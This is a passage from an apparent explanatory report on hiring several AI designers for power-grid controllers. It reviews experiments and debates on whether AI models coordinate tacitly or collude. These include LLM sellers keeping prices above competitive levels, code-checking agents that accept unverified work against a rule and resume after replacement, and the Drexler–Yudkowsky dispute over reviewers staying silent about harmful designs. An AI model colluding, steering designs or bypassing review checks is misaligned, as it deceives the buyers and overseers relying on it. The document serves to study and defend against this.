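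One response is to divide the central job as well. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* proposes that some AI systems compete to draft plans, humans make the final choice with advice from other systems, and further systems carry out the work and monitor it. The humans can still choose only among plans that AI systems drafted. A buyer could also have human engineers write the shared specification and leave the parts to AI designers. Both arrangements take time and staff. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vendor diversification* warns that using many suppliers can raise costs and make products harder to connect, and advises buyers to start by identifying their most critical functions.

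### Deciding who designs what

How jobs are assigned can matter as much as the number of designers. Newell and colleagues considered a network of 20 nodes and three operating systems, which an attacker has a 10, 15 and 20 percent chance of breaking into. A successful attack takes over every node that runs that system. Using the safest system everywhere keeps 90 percent of client connections working on average. The best placement of all three keeps 99.7 percent, because any one surviving system is enough to connect every client. Across 100,000 random placements, the average was 93.1 percent and the worst was 75.1 percent, below the 80 percent from using the weakest system everywhere. Random placement can put the same system on every route between two clients.

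Parts that back each other up should therefore come from different designers, preferably dissimilar ones. *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources* (Li, Feng and Hankin, 2018) measures resemblance by dividing the number of security flaws two products share by the number found in either. Windows 8.1 and Windows 10 scored 0.70, while Windows 10 and the Linux-based Ubuntu 14.04 had no recorded flaws in common. In the paper's example of eight connected computers running two products, an attack on one product can't reach its target if the products share no flaws, but gets through about 12.5 percent of the time if they share half. A buyer could score pairs of AI designers the same way, using their errors on test jobs.

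Assigning the thousand similar controllers at random, rather than by a fixed plan, lets the utility compare the designers' habits without paying for duplicate designs. If each designer gets 500 jobs at random, any large difference in how often they choose the pause must come from the designers and not the jobs. A gap of 10 percentage points would be about three times the standard error. The comparison will still miss any habit the designers share. Randomizing separately within each region also prevents one designer from getting most of a region's jobs by chance.

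Assigning jobs to designers at random protects less against steering than drawing lots among finished designs. A designer that receives its jobs in advance knows whether it got the plants it wanted, and can behave honestly if it didn't.

Whoever makes the assignments should have no stake in the result. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. An AI system that both assembled the parts and chose their designers might similarly favour designers that went along with its choices.

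Buyers can combine division with duplication. For chips built from several vendors' circuit blocks, Rajendran, Zhang and colleagues (2013) used checks that catch wrong outputs while the chip runs, and rules about which vendor's block performs which operation. The rules are meant to keep blocks from the same vendor from working together. A later article, *Building trustworthy systems using untrusted components*, combines duplication, diversity and isolation for the same purpose.

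| Scheme | Flaw | Unintended lean | Deliberate steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate everything and vote | Outvotes a flaw found in only one design | Strengthens whatever most designers prefer | Outvotes a trap in one design if it affects an output the voter checks |
| Divide by component | Confines a flaw to one kind of part, but no rival design exposes it | Leaves the lean intact within each kind of part | Limits what each designer controls, but adds parties that could set a trap |
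| Assign similar jobs at random | Confines a flaw to one designer's share | Averages the designers' habits and makes differences measurable | Stops a designer from choosing its targets, but not from using those it gets |
| Rotate designers over time | Confines a flaw to certain years' designs, unless successors copy it | Averages habits, less so if successors copy old designs | Interrupts long plans, but a known schedule allows preparation |
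| Duplicate critical parts, divide the rest | Exposes differing flaws where failure costs most | Reveals differing habits only in the duplicated parts | Protects critical parts if the others can't interfere with them |

The scheme in the last row requires the buyer to know which parts are critical. In California in 2016, no single inverter was critical, so a utility that duplicated only the parts whose individual failure would matter would have left the inverters out. A thousand small controllers would be just as easy to overlook. Assigning those controllers to designers at random costs little and doesn't require anyone to predict which of their settings will matter.

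## Making the same choices without communicating

Using several designers does less to limit any one's influence if they coordinate, so the case for using several assumes that they don't. Even if a buyer cuts the channels between two AI designers, they might still coordinate, as people often do without exchanging messages.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explored how people make the same choice without communicating. He asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if neither could contact the other. Any time and place would work as long as both chose it, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A *focal point* is an option like this one, which stands out enough that separate parties pick it without communicating.

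### Habit, expectation and shared purpose

Suppose two AI designers both make the invented utility's plants pause during a voltage dip. Each may do so from habit, without considering the other. One may choose the pause because it predicts that the other will, which can be innocent, since a plant that behaves like its neighbours is easier to maintain. Or the two may share a goal that requires many plants to pause, and each chooses the pause because it expects the other to do its part.

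The designs would look the same in all three cases, but they would change under different conditions. A designer acting from habit should make the same choice even after learning that nobody else is working on the grid, while one acting on what it expects other designers to do might not. A designer acting for a shared purpose might also change its choice if matching stopped serving that purpose, for example because the grid operator had bought enough reserve to cover every plant.

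In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) tested whether habit alone explains why people choose the same answer without communicating. They asked some people simply to give an answer and rewarded others for giving the same answer as a partner they couldn't contact. The rewarded group matched more often, so habit wasn't the only cause.

Researchers often measure matching with the *coordination index*, the chance that two randomly chosen players made the same choice. If *m*ⱼ of *n* players chose option *j*, then

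index = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

For example, suppose six of ten designers pick the same option out of five, and the other four designers each pick a different one of the remaining options. Counting each pair in both orders, 6 × 5 = 30 of the 10 × 9 = 90 pairs match, so the index is 0.33. If everyone had picked at random, the expected index would be 0.2. With only ten designers, its standard deviation would be about 0.06, so 0.33 is suggestive but not conclusive.

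### How often models match when nobody asks them to

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question came with one of three instructions. Under "pick", the player chose any option. Under "guess", the player predicted a partner's choice. Under "coordinate", both players earned a reward if they chose the same option.

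The table gives the index multiplied by the number of options, so that 1 is the level expected by chance.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
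| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models matched each other more often than people did, and the gap was clearest under "pick", where matching earned nothing. People's answers there were only slightly more alike than chance. Their matching above chance was 14 to 17 percent of what they achieved under "coordinate", compared with 81 to 87 percent for the two model families. Most of the models' apparent coordination therefore comes from a habit of giving the same answers.

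One question offered a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People gave varied answers when picking, but most chose money when they needed to match, and their score rose from 1.46 to 4.33. The models scored 2.8 when picking and 2.71 when trying to match.

The models within each of those families are closely related. When Aharon and colleagues mixed seven models from three families, the models still matched more often than people under "pick", but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions under the other two instructions. Models from one family matched more often because their answers varied less.

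More reasoning didn't help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the lists. Many models chose 1979 from a list of years because it was the only prime number. Choosing the first option could matter more among designers than it did in the experiment, because two designers working from one specification see its options in the same order. In the VIBench tests, a provider's place in a list strongly affected how often agents chose it.

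A cultural prompt, which told the model to choose as a person from Amsterdam or Nottingham would, did help. On the Amsterdam questions, it raised the Qwen models' score from 1.92 to 2.80 under "coordinate" and from 1.77 to 2.98 under "pick". The second increase is more worrying for a buyer because it means that shared background text can make models' answers converge even when the models have no reason to match.

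### Matching on purpose

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, give better evidence that models can also match deliberately. They put 12 open-ended questions to 16 models and 301 people, asking them, for example, to name a city or a colour. Some versions of the questions rewarded matching a partner's answer, and others rewarded giving a different one. The table shows the percentage of pairs that gave the same answer.

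| | People | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14 | 58 | 37 |
| Reward for matching | 31 | 72 | 53 |
| Reward for differing | 4 | 27 | 9 |

Habit again accounts for most of the matching, but not all. When the models could name any positive number, they chose 1 only 5.8 percent of the time, compared with 78.8 percent when they were rewarded for matching. They were evidently looking for an answer that others would also choose, and different models often chose the same one.

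The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer as its copy 92 or 93 percent of the time regardless of the reward, which looks like pure habit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched its copy 61 percent of the time with no reward, 85 percent when matching was rewarded and 12 percent when differing was rewarded.

Ballestero and colleagues also told some models that their partner was an exact copy and others that it was a person. The models' written reasoning about the partner changed, but on average they matched about as often as before. The models may have looked for the most obvious answer in general instead of predicting a particular partner's choice. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) similarly found that some models, mostly weaker ones, relied on surface habits when both players had the same information.

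A smaller experiment, *Can LLMs coordinate?*, gave 75 short prompts to five reasoning models from different companies and told them to match each other's answers. On average, each model matched 1.7 of the other four, or 43 percent, less than the experimenter had expected. But some of the successes were impressive. When asked for "a minor lake", all five answered "pond".

### When more than one option stands out

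*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker coordination in games where several conventions seem equally natural. In one game, an agent sees whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog and can signal to its partner by switching on a light, without losing points. The pair gains 10 points if the partner guesses correctly and loses 10 if it doesn't, but the rules don't specify what the light means. The first agent can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall, so that its partner sees the animal and the pair is sure of a net gain of 5.

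Removing the wall is the best choice for agents that have no agreed code. But Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat, GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each model described its own code as the natural one in its reasoning. Agents running different models scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed.

Agents that wrote programs to play the games did even worse. Some programs put the animals in alphabetical order and let "on" stand for the cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which made "off" stand for the cat. In a similar game where the labels suggested only one obvious code, A for 1 and C for 2, the programs coordinated almost perfectly.

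Newer models weren't reliably better at this. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, though Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned more.

AI agents seem to find it harder to match each other's choices in larger groups. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (*Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, 2026) had copies of 13 models play one-round games without communicating. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna usually beat the score that game theory predicts for players with no shared signal. In games with four to six agents and three options, almost every model tested scored below that baseline. The researchers left the two strongest models out of the group games because of cost, so it is unclear how well leading models would do in larger groups.

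### What silent coordination among designers would require

Suppose again that five designers each make 200 of the utility's thousand plants, and that the grid's 300 megawatts of reserve can cover a pause by one designer's plants but not by two designers' plants. Suppose also that two of the designers have some aim that a large outage would serve. Four things must be true for them to cause one without communicating.

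The same open choice has to recur, so that one decision about it affects many plants. There is good evidence that this happens. In software, agents carry early choices into later files, and in California in 2016, many solar farms used the same few inverter settings.

One option also has to stand out to both designers. The evidence that this happens is mixed. Different models often agree on a city or a number but can disagree about what a light means. Nobody seems to have measured whether they agree on voltage limits or delays. A default printed in a widely used standard would be an obvious focal point, and many inverter makers had taken their settings from one. If the designers' habits conflict, they will probably conflict in job after job.

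Matching has to achieve something that neither designer could achieve alone. The arithmetic of the grid makes this possible, but a designer must also want the result, and these experiments provide no evidence that one would, because the researchers supplied the goal. Real designers would also get less help from experience, because a player in a matching game can earn a reward on every question, while one more pausing plant has no visible effect until hundreds of others pause too.

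Finally, each designer has to expect the other to see the same opportunity and act on it. This is the condition most likely to fail. In the experiments, models were told that they had a partner and what the partner would gain, but a designer working on a controller may not know who else is designing for the grid, let alone what their goals are. Even with that information, the models in the light game often misjudged how a partner would interpret a signal.

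Designers could study controllers that are already installed to see how others had made the same choice, instead of guessing. *Group size effects and collective misalignment* (2025) cites evidence that groups of models can develop a shared bias while agreeing on words for things, even when no model started out biased. Those models interacted with one another, so the result doesn't show that separate designers could do the same. But a shared body of code gives designers a slow way to interact, even if the buyer has blocked all messages between them.

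A buyer could test for these possibilities by giving designers the same controller specification under three conditions. The first would mention no other designer, the second would say that a different company's model was designing the rest of the plants, and the third would also describe a goal that many pausing plants would serve. Equally common pauses in all three would suggest habit. An increase in the second condition would suggest that designers were acting on expectations about the other model, and a further increase in the third would show that they could coordinate for a purpose they were given. It wouldn't show that they already had such a purpose, and a designer that suspected a test might behave differently.

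### Randomising or fixing the choice

A buyer can stop designers from making matching choices without knowing why they match. If a choice is arbitrary, the buyer can make it at random. The utility could have every controller support both behaviours and use an ordinary random-number program to make each plant pause with a probability of 20 percent. About 200 of the thousand plants would then pause during a dip, with a standard deviation of about 13, whatever the designers preferred. That is well within a 300-megawatt reserve.

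The buyer should make the draw itself, because models are poor at choosing randomly. Ballestero and colleagues asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random. Two copies of a model still agreed 12 percent of the time, and two different models agreed 4 percent of the time. Raising a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its output is, made only a small difference.

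Identical designers need some source of difference to make different choices. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) explains that identical agents with identical information can't reliably choose different options without randomness. In one task from *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical agents succeeded 0.7 percent of the time at a temperature of zero and 11.3 percent at the highest temperature. Numbering the agents raised success to 92.7 percent even at a temperature of zero. A buyer could also number the designers and, for example, tell odd-numbered ones to use one default and even-numbered ones another.

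Asking designers to differ takes less effort. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, a reward for differing cut agreement between different models from 37 to 9 percent. But the models' reasoning shows that they often looked for obscure answers, and an obscure setting may be a bad choice for a power plant.

Some choices can't vary, such as the format of the messages that controllers exchange, so the buyer has to fix them in the specification. These choices are easy to check, but a wrong one does the most damage when every design has to follow it. If the utility ordered every plant to pause during a dip, it could lose all 1,000 megawatts at once.

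Shared instructions can also create a focal point by accident. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of rules telling agents to avoid arbitrary conventions. In the light game, agents running different models then consistently removed the wall. The rules reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2, but they also discouraged agents from forming useful conventions as they played. A common rulebook could therefore work against a buyer who wants designers to differ, because it may lead them all to the same cautious option.

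The buyer could instead give designers differently worded specifications and shuffle any lists of options. This is easy to do, but its effects are hard to predict. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", some models became more likely to remove the wall and others less likely.

Each yes-or-no choice that is randomised doubles the number of possible kinds of controller. Three choices produce eight kinds, which engineers could test and maintain, but thirty produce more than a billion. Almost certainly no two of the thousand controllers would then be alike, and a repair that worked on one might fail on another. The utility would have to decide which few choices matter most when hundreds of plants make them together.

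## Whether capable AI designers would collude

*Collusion* means that designers, or a designer and its checker, cooperate against the interests of the people who rely on them. Two designers that make the same choice without communicating are not necessarily colluding, because they may have no purpose in common. AI researchers have debated for years whether capable systems would collude, but they usually have in mind systems far more capable than today's.

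One way to get trustworthy answers from AI systems that nobody trusts individually is to have several systems propose answers and several others criticise them. This fails if they all collude, but Drexler is optimistic about avoiding that. In 2019 he listed five conditions that make collusion easier and five opposite conditions that make it harder. A later version of the list, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds communication as a sixth condition.

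| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Partial collusion | Enough to succeed | Fails if anyone refuses |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposing goals |
| Communication | Free between any two systems | Only through limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to the others | Made once and mostly hidden |
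| Knowledge of these conditions | Common to all the systems | Patchy or absent |

Drexler argues that the conditions in the right-hand column are practical because engineers often want them anyway. Competing proposals improve the quality of the answers, and any one of several critics might expose a deception. A model that starts each job with no memory of earlier ones gives more consistent results and can't build up a record of favours with other systems. He argues that even a superintelligent system would recognize that its judges and competitors were unlike itself and conclude that deceiving people with their help was too risky.

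### The dispute between Drexler and Yudkowsky

In a 2022 online discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that people can't expect to stop 20 systems much smarter than themselves from cooperating if all 20 would gain by it. Each system could predict how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. Even systems with different goals could all benefit from a deal, unless their goals were exactly or nearly opposite.

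One AI designer might want to steer work towards a particular cloud provider and another towards a particular chipmaker. Even if neither cares about the other's aim, both gain if they approve each other's designs. Yudkowsky thinks the buyer can't join such a deal because people can't predict the systems well enough to know when the systems would keep their side of it. If people could, they could bargain with one system and wouldn't need several.

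Yudkowsky also saw a danger in the checking itself, because systems that try to catch one another's deceptions have to think about deception and about other minds. He thought it safer, though still not safe, to build one system that thinks only about its engineering problem.

Drexler replied that this objection treats every capable system as a mind with lasting goals of its own. In Drexler's view, many kinds of system can be intelligent, and a system can do a limited task extremely well without having goals beyond it. Drexler also claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so refuting the argument would require showing that collusion survives in every arrangement. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof, and accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but doubted that weak systems could do enough to protect people from stronger ones.

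Much of the disagreement is about whether the systems' decisions to cooperate are independent. Suppose each reviewer of a harmful design has a 20 percent chance of reporting it. If the reviewers decide independently, two will both stay silent 64 percent of the time, but 20 will all stay silent only about 1 percent of the time (0.8²⁰). If they all reason the same way and reach the same decision, all 20 will stay silent 80 percent of the time, as one would. Drexler expects deliberately varied systems to behave more like the independent reviewers, while Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to see the same reason to cooperate, however different they are.

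Drexler accepted that copies of one model might support one another's deceptions, and said that people should sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information. A buyer could reasonably treat models that share most of their lineage the same way.

David Dalrymple, who proposed a design for safer AI systems called the Open Agency Architecture, was convinced that people could make collusion very unlikely, but only with careful design and a large group of systems. Dalrymple agreed with Yudkowsky that if there are only two systems, with no constraints on them, collusion becomes almost certain as capability increases. Dalrymple also favoured methods in which AI makes a search faster but can't affect whether the result is correct. For instance, an AI system might suggest where a program should look for the cheapest design, while the program proves that no cheaper one exists.

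Drexler's argument is a good reason not to dismiss using several systems. But a buyer needs to know whether the arrangement on offer is a good one, and an argument that some good arrangement exists doesn't show that.

### Drexler's conditions in a market for AI designers

Drexler imagined people building a group of systems for a purpose, but a buyer of designs chooses from an existing market, where most of the conditions that make collusion easier are present by default. There are only a few leading developers, and their models are similar. The same models repeatedly do similar jobs and can often read one another's published code. The main suppliers are also widely known.

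Whether partial collusion is enough depends on what the designers are trying to do. If one designer hides a trap in a controller, a single reviewer who finds and reports it can defeat the plan, so every reviewer able to find it must collude. But if five designers share the invented utility's plants equally, two of them can exceed the grid's 300-megawatt reserve by choosing the pause, and an honest reviewer of any one controller has nothing to report. The critics Drexler proposes are much better suited to catching wrong answers than to catching choices that are acceptable individually but harmful together.

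A buyer can make partial collusion less useful by giving each designer a smaller share of the work. With ten designers designing 100 plants each, four would have to collude to exceed the reserve. The buyer can't create five new frontier developers, but human engineers and older models could do some of the work.

Communication is harder to control. A buyer can block messages between designers and keep one designer's files from another, though this makes it harder to build parts that fit together. The buyer can also withhold from a designer who else is working on the grid, but a capable model might infer it. The buyer cannot withdraw designs that are already public.

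Drexler recommends starting each job with a fresh copy of the model, which has no memory of earlier jobs. But every copy shares the tendencies the model learned in training, and a fresh copy can also pick up a pattern from existing designs if its job requires it to read them.

### Experiments with AI sellers

Much of the experimental evidence comes from simulated markets. Language models set prices for competing sellers over repeated rounds, without exchanging messages, and researchers check whether prices rise above the competitive level. Economists can calculate exactly both that level and the monopoly price, which would maximise the sellers' joint profit. The results don't carry over directly to design, because the researchers tell each agent to maximise profit and show it the outcome of every round, whereas a designer has no such assigned aim and may never learn what its choices achieved.

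In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) changed several of the relevant conditions one at a time. They used open models from DeepSeek and ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Final price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Distance from competitive to monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 100% |
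| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 42% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 26% |

The third column gives the published results, which compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47. The competitive price falls as sellers join, so the last column adjusts for this, on the assumption that demand follows the formula in Lee (2026), *Who Leads and Who Collects*. That formula matches the published competitive and monopoly prices for two sellers. On that assumption, three sellers reached the full monopoly price, so a buyer who goes from two designers to three might gain nothing. With five sellers, the price was still about a quarter of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Adding sellers eventually weakened collusion, as Drexler would expect, but less than the published percentages suggest.

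Keppo and colleagues also paired a larger model with a smaller one. Prices still ended 21 percent above the competitive level, although they took more than twice as long to settle. Pairing a language model with a much simpler program that learns by trial and error reduced the figure to between 2 and 8 percent, and prices never settled. The two language models were closely related, however, so this experiment can't show what happens when the models come from different companies.

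Lee tested that directly, with four sellers and the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run, and scored each market's profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. Markets with four copies of the same model scored 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. The GPT markets scored −0.15, but only because prices drifted so high that customers left.

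Mixed markets scored 0.31 on average and single-model markets 0.40, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But a market with two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers scored 0.92, higher than markets with only Gemini or only Claude sellers. Gemini opened with the highest price, and both models mostly stopped responding to small price cuts once the market had settled.

Collusion clearly fell only in the market with one seller from each company, which scored 0.02. The drop may have come from the diversity of models or from GPT's instability. Prices settled in 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT and 102 of the 120 that didn't. Lee didn't test three different models without GPT, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

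As Lee reports, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found in 2026 that two models from different companies colluded about as much as two copies of one model. The models acted as sellers choosing quantities instead of prices, so such collusion isn't limited to price competition. A buyer therefore can't count on a second vendor to prevent it.

### Changing what the agents know

Limiting information looks more promising. When Keppo and colleagues hid one seller's past prices from the other, the final price fell from 22 to 7 percent above the competitive level. With OpenAI's more capable GPT-5-mini, it was still 42 percent above, down from 57. If that difference reflects capability, hiding information may help less as models improve, though each GPT-5-mini result comes from only five runs.

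Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, also found that the set-up around a model can greatly affect how it prices. Agents that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries and only occasionally changed their pricing plans moved towards competitive prices when they faced one another. The set-ups differed in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of information. For a buyer of designs, the nearest equivalent to the second set-up would be to give each designer the requirements its part must meet without showing it how the others settled their open choices.

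Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. With the instruction, two GPT-5-mini sellers went from pricing 57 percent above the competitive level to 29 percent below it. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, an instruction alone didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Adding an instruction takes almost no effort, so a buyer might as well include one. But it gives little protection against deliberate steering, since a designer that is working against the buyer may ignore it.

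### Agents that check each other's code

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied a task closer to design. Two agents each checked a piece of code and then decided whether to accept the other's work. A rule allowed them to accept it only after seeing a complete record of how the other agent did its check, but the record was always too long to send. The agents earned a reward for judging the work correctly, which usually meant accepting it, because the work was usually sound. Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both agents accepted anyway. Shi and colleagues, who designed the task, had seen this in 94 percent of trials across ten models.

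This is a mild form of collusion, since nobody could have accepted good work without breaking the rule. The experiment is more useful for showing what happens after agents have begun to cooperate. Cahyono saved 45 pairs of agents at that point, 15 for each of three models, and changed one condition at a time. When the agents learned that the rewards had stopped, both agents in a pair still accepted in 56 percent of rounds with OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, 100 percent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97 percent with Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

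Replacing one agent didn't reliably help either. A fresh copy of the same model never accepted the unverified work if the rewards had stopped, but if they continued, it followed the rule at first and often learned to break it. Even when the replacement was a different company's model, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. If a buyer replaces one of two colluding designers but leaves the same incentives in place, collusion may soon return.

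Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case if the rewards had also stopped. If the rewards continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 2 of 15 runs for GPT-6-Luna, 4 of 15 for Gemini and all 15 for DeepSeek. Fresh copies are therefore only a partial remedy, because they can learn to collude again from the same incentives.

The most effective change was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono let the agents send complete records and planted faults in one agent's work. Agents that had been colluding, and whose memories were left intact, accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. A buyer who has one AI designer review another's work should therefore make sure the reviewer can get everything the rules require it to check.

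## Dual sourcing

Dual sourcing lets a buyer drop one of its AI designers even if it can't rule out collusion between them. This works only if the second supplier is already qualified, meaning that its version of the item has passed the buyer's tests.

A *copied* second source builds the item from the first supplier's drawings. This protects the buyer against a factory fire or a sudden price rise, but it repeats every choice in the original design. A *separately designed* second source develops its own item for the same job, so it may make the open choices differently. If the invented utility hired a second factory to build its first designer's controllers, 90 percent of the plants would still pause during a voltage dip, however the utility split its orders between the factories.

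### Intel's copied processors

When Intel launched its 8086 processor in 1978, customers insisted that other companies also make it under licence. The Chip Letter lists Fujitsu, Mitsubishi, Harris and AMD among those that did. AMD had built much of its business this way. From 1971 to 1981 it was the second source for 12 semiconductor products and the original source for none, while Intel's figures were the reverse.

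A second supplier that copies a design depends on the original designer's cooperation. Intel and AMD signed a technology exchange agreement in 1982, but Intel didn't hand over the design of its 386 processor, launched in 1985. AMD sued in 1987 to force arbitration. The arbitrator found fault with both companies and gave AMD rights to the Intel technology in the 386, including its microcode, the built-in instructions that control how the processor carries out each command. An appeals court reversed the award in June 1993 (Los Angeles Times, 1993), and California's Supreme Court restored it in December 1994. AMD had started selling its version in 1991, so most customers had only one supplier for more than five years.

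Another company, Chips and Technologies, designed 386-compatible processors without Intel's microcode. The industry analyst Michael Slater reported at the time that Intel sued it for patent infringement in 1992, days after the arbitration ruling. Even a separate design can therefore depend on the first supplier's legal rights. The new processors also had to run programs written for Intel's, so their designs could differ mainly in ways that didn't change what those programs did.

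### Two engines for American fighters

The US Air Force used separately designed engines in its F-15 and F-16 fighters. Both planes originally had versions of Pratt & Whitney's F100, which entered service in 1974. The engine wore out quickly and sometimes stalled so badly that the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight, which was especially dangerous in the single-engine F-16. Camm's *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* explains that the Air Force and Pratt couldn't agree on who should pay for repairs. In 1979 the Air Force began funding an alternative from General Electric (GE).

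The two companies solved the same problems in different ways. GE started with its engine for the B-1 bomber and scaled parts of it for a fighter, while Pratt changed selected parts of the F100. The Pentagon spent more than $376 million to develop GE's engine and $600 million to improve Pratt's (Bolkcom, 2009, *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine*).

In February 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 engines from GE and 40 from Pratt. *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* (2025) recounts that Pratt nearly got nothing because its prices rose sharply for anything less than the whole order. The Air Force included it anyway to keep the competition going. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition*, an audit for Congress published that April, found that the split cost more than giving the whole order to either company, but judged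 it reasonable. The Air Force had cited future savings, more responsive contractors, greater wartime production capacity and protection against disruption.

The shares did change, and for fiscal 1990 Pratt won 138 of 231 engines, or 60 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business*. But an F-16 built for one engine couldn't take the other, so the Air Force could change suppliers only for new aircraft.

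Estimates of how much the competition saved depend on what its costs are compared with. *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan, 2007), a later GAO testimony, reports savings of about 21 percent over the engines' life cycle, based on the first four years' costs and the program's original estimate. *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition* (Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues, 2012) estimates what engines would have cost as a single supplier gained experience, and finds that this competition and a smaller one saved 11 to 18 percent of purchase costs. The second method is more convincing because it doesn't credit competition with savings that experience would have produced anyway. Bolkcom adds that, according to most studies, the main motive was to make contractors more responsive, not to save money.

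In the smaller competition, from 1986 to 1989, Pratt competed with GE to build GE's F404 engine from GE's drawings. Officials told Sullivan that this made the contractors somewhat more responsive but produced no competition in design. Any flaw in the drawings could have appeared in both companies' engines.

The evidence that separate designs made the engines more reliable is weaker. Woolsey and colleagues found that the competing engines were more reliable than the early F100, but no more reliable than engines of the same period that faced no competition. Better testing methods introduced in the 1970s may explain the improvement.

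### The cancelled engine for the F-35

The Pentagon also planned two interchangeable engines for the F-35 fighter, Pratt's F135 and the F136 from GE and Rolls-Royce. It tried to cancel the F136 in its fiscal 2007 budget, and Congress ordered independent studies.

The studies' estimates differed widely. Sullivan estimated that competition would cost an extra $3.6 to $4.5 billion and would pay for itself if it saved 10.3 to 12.3 percent. Woolsey and colleagues put the extra cost at $8.8 billion. To recover that, competition would have had to save 40 percent of purchase costs, which they considered implausible, or 18 percent of all costs if the companies also competed for maintenance and support. Bolkcom summarises the results of a Pentagon cost group, which put the required saving at 25.6 percent even with competition for support.

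Much of the gap between the first two estimates comes from Sullivan's assumption that a second engine would add nothing to the cost of keeping the aircraft flying. Woolsey and colleagues estimated $4.6 billion for things such as extra repairs, separate software support and engineering staff for each design. Without that amount, their total would be about $4.2 billion, within Sullivan's range, although the two studies used dollars from different years.

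GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011) reports that the Pentagon's detailed comparison in 2007 slightly favoured one engine and its limited update in 2009 slightly favoured two. In 2010 the Pentagon projected that preparing the second engine for competition would cost another $2.9 billion through 2016, which it considered unaffordable. It ended the contract in April 2011 without doing a new full cost-benefit analysis.

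These calculations don't include the value of the protection that a second design offers against a shared fault. Woolsey and colleagues mention an engine problem that affected two thirds of the Marine Corps' AV-8B jets for up to a year, and another that grounded every B-1B bomber from December 1990 to February 1991. In 2022, GAO reported that the Pentagon's plans allowed for 6 percent of F-35s to be out of action because of their engines, compared with 1 percent or less for its other fighters, and that the Pentagon had met that goal in only one of the previous 14 months. But officials blamed a lack of repair capacity, according to Bloomberg (2022), so these figures don't show that the engine's design was at fault. A second engine might have helped only if it had come with its own repair shops.

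### The cost of splitting an order

Splitting an order raises costs because suppliers become more efficient as they produce more. Suppose each doubling of a supplier's output cuts its average cost per controller by 10 percent. Halving the output then raises the average cost by 11 percent (1/0.9), so competition has to cut prices by 10 percent for the buyer to break even.

For other divisions, let *s* be the second supplier's share. The total cost, compared with buying everything from one supplier, is

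*s*^0.848 + (1 − *s*)^0.848

The exponent is 1 + log₂(0.9). The table applies the formula to the invented utility, whose first designer chooses the pause 90 percent of the time. It assumes that the second supplier has its own design and chooses the pause 50 percent of the time.

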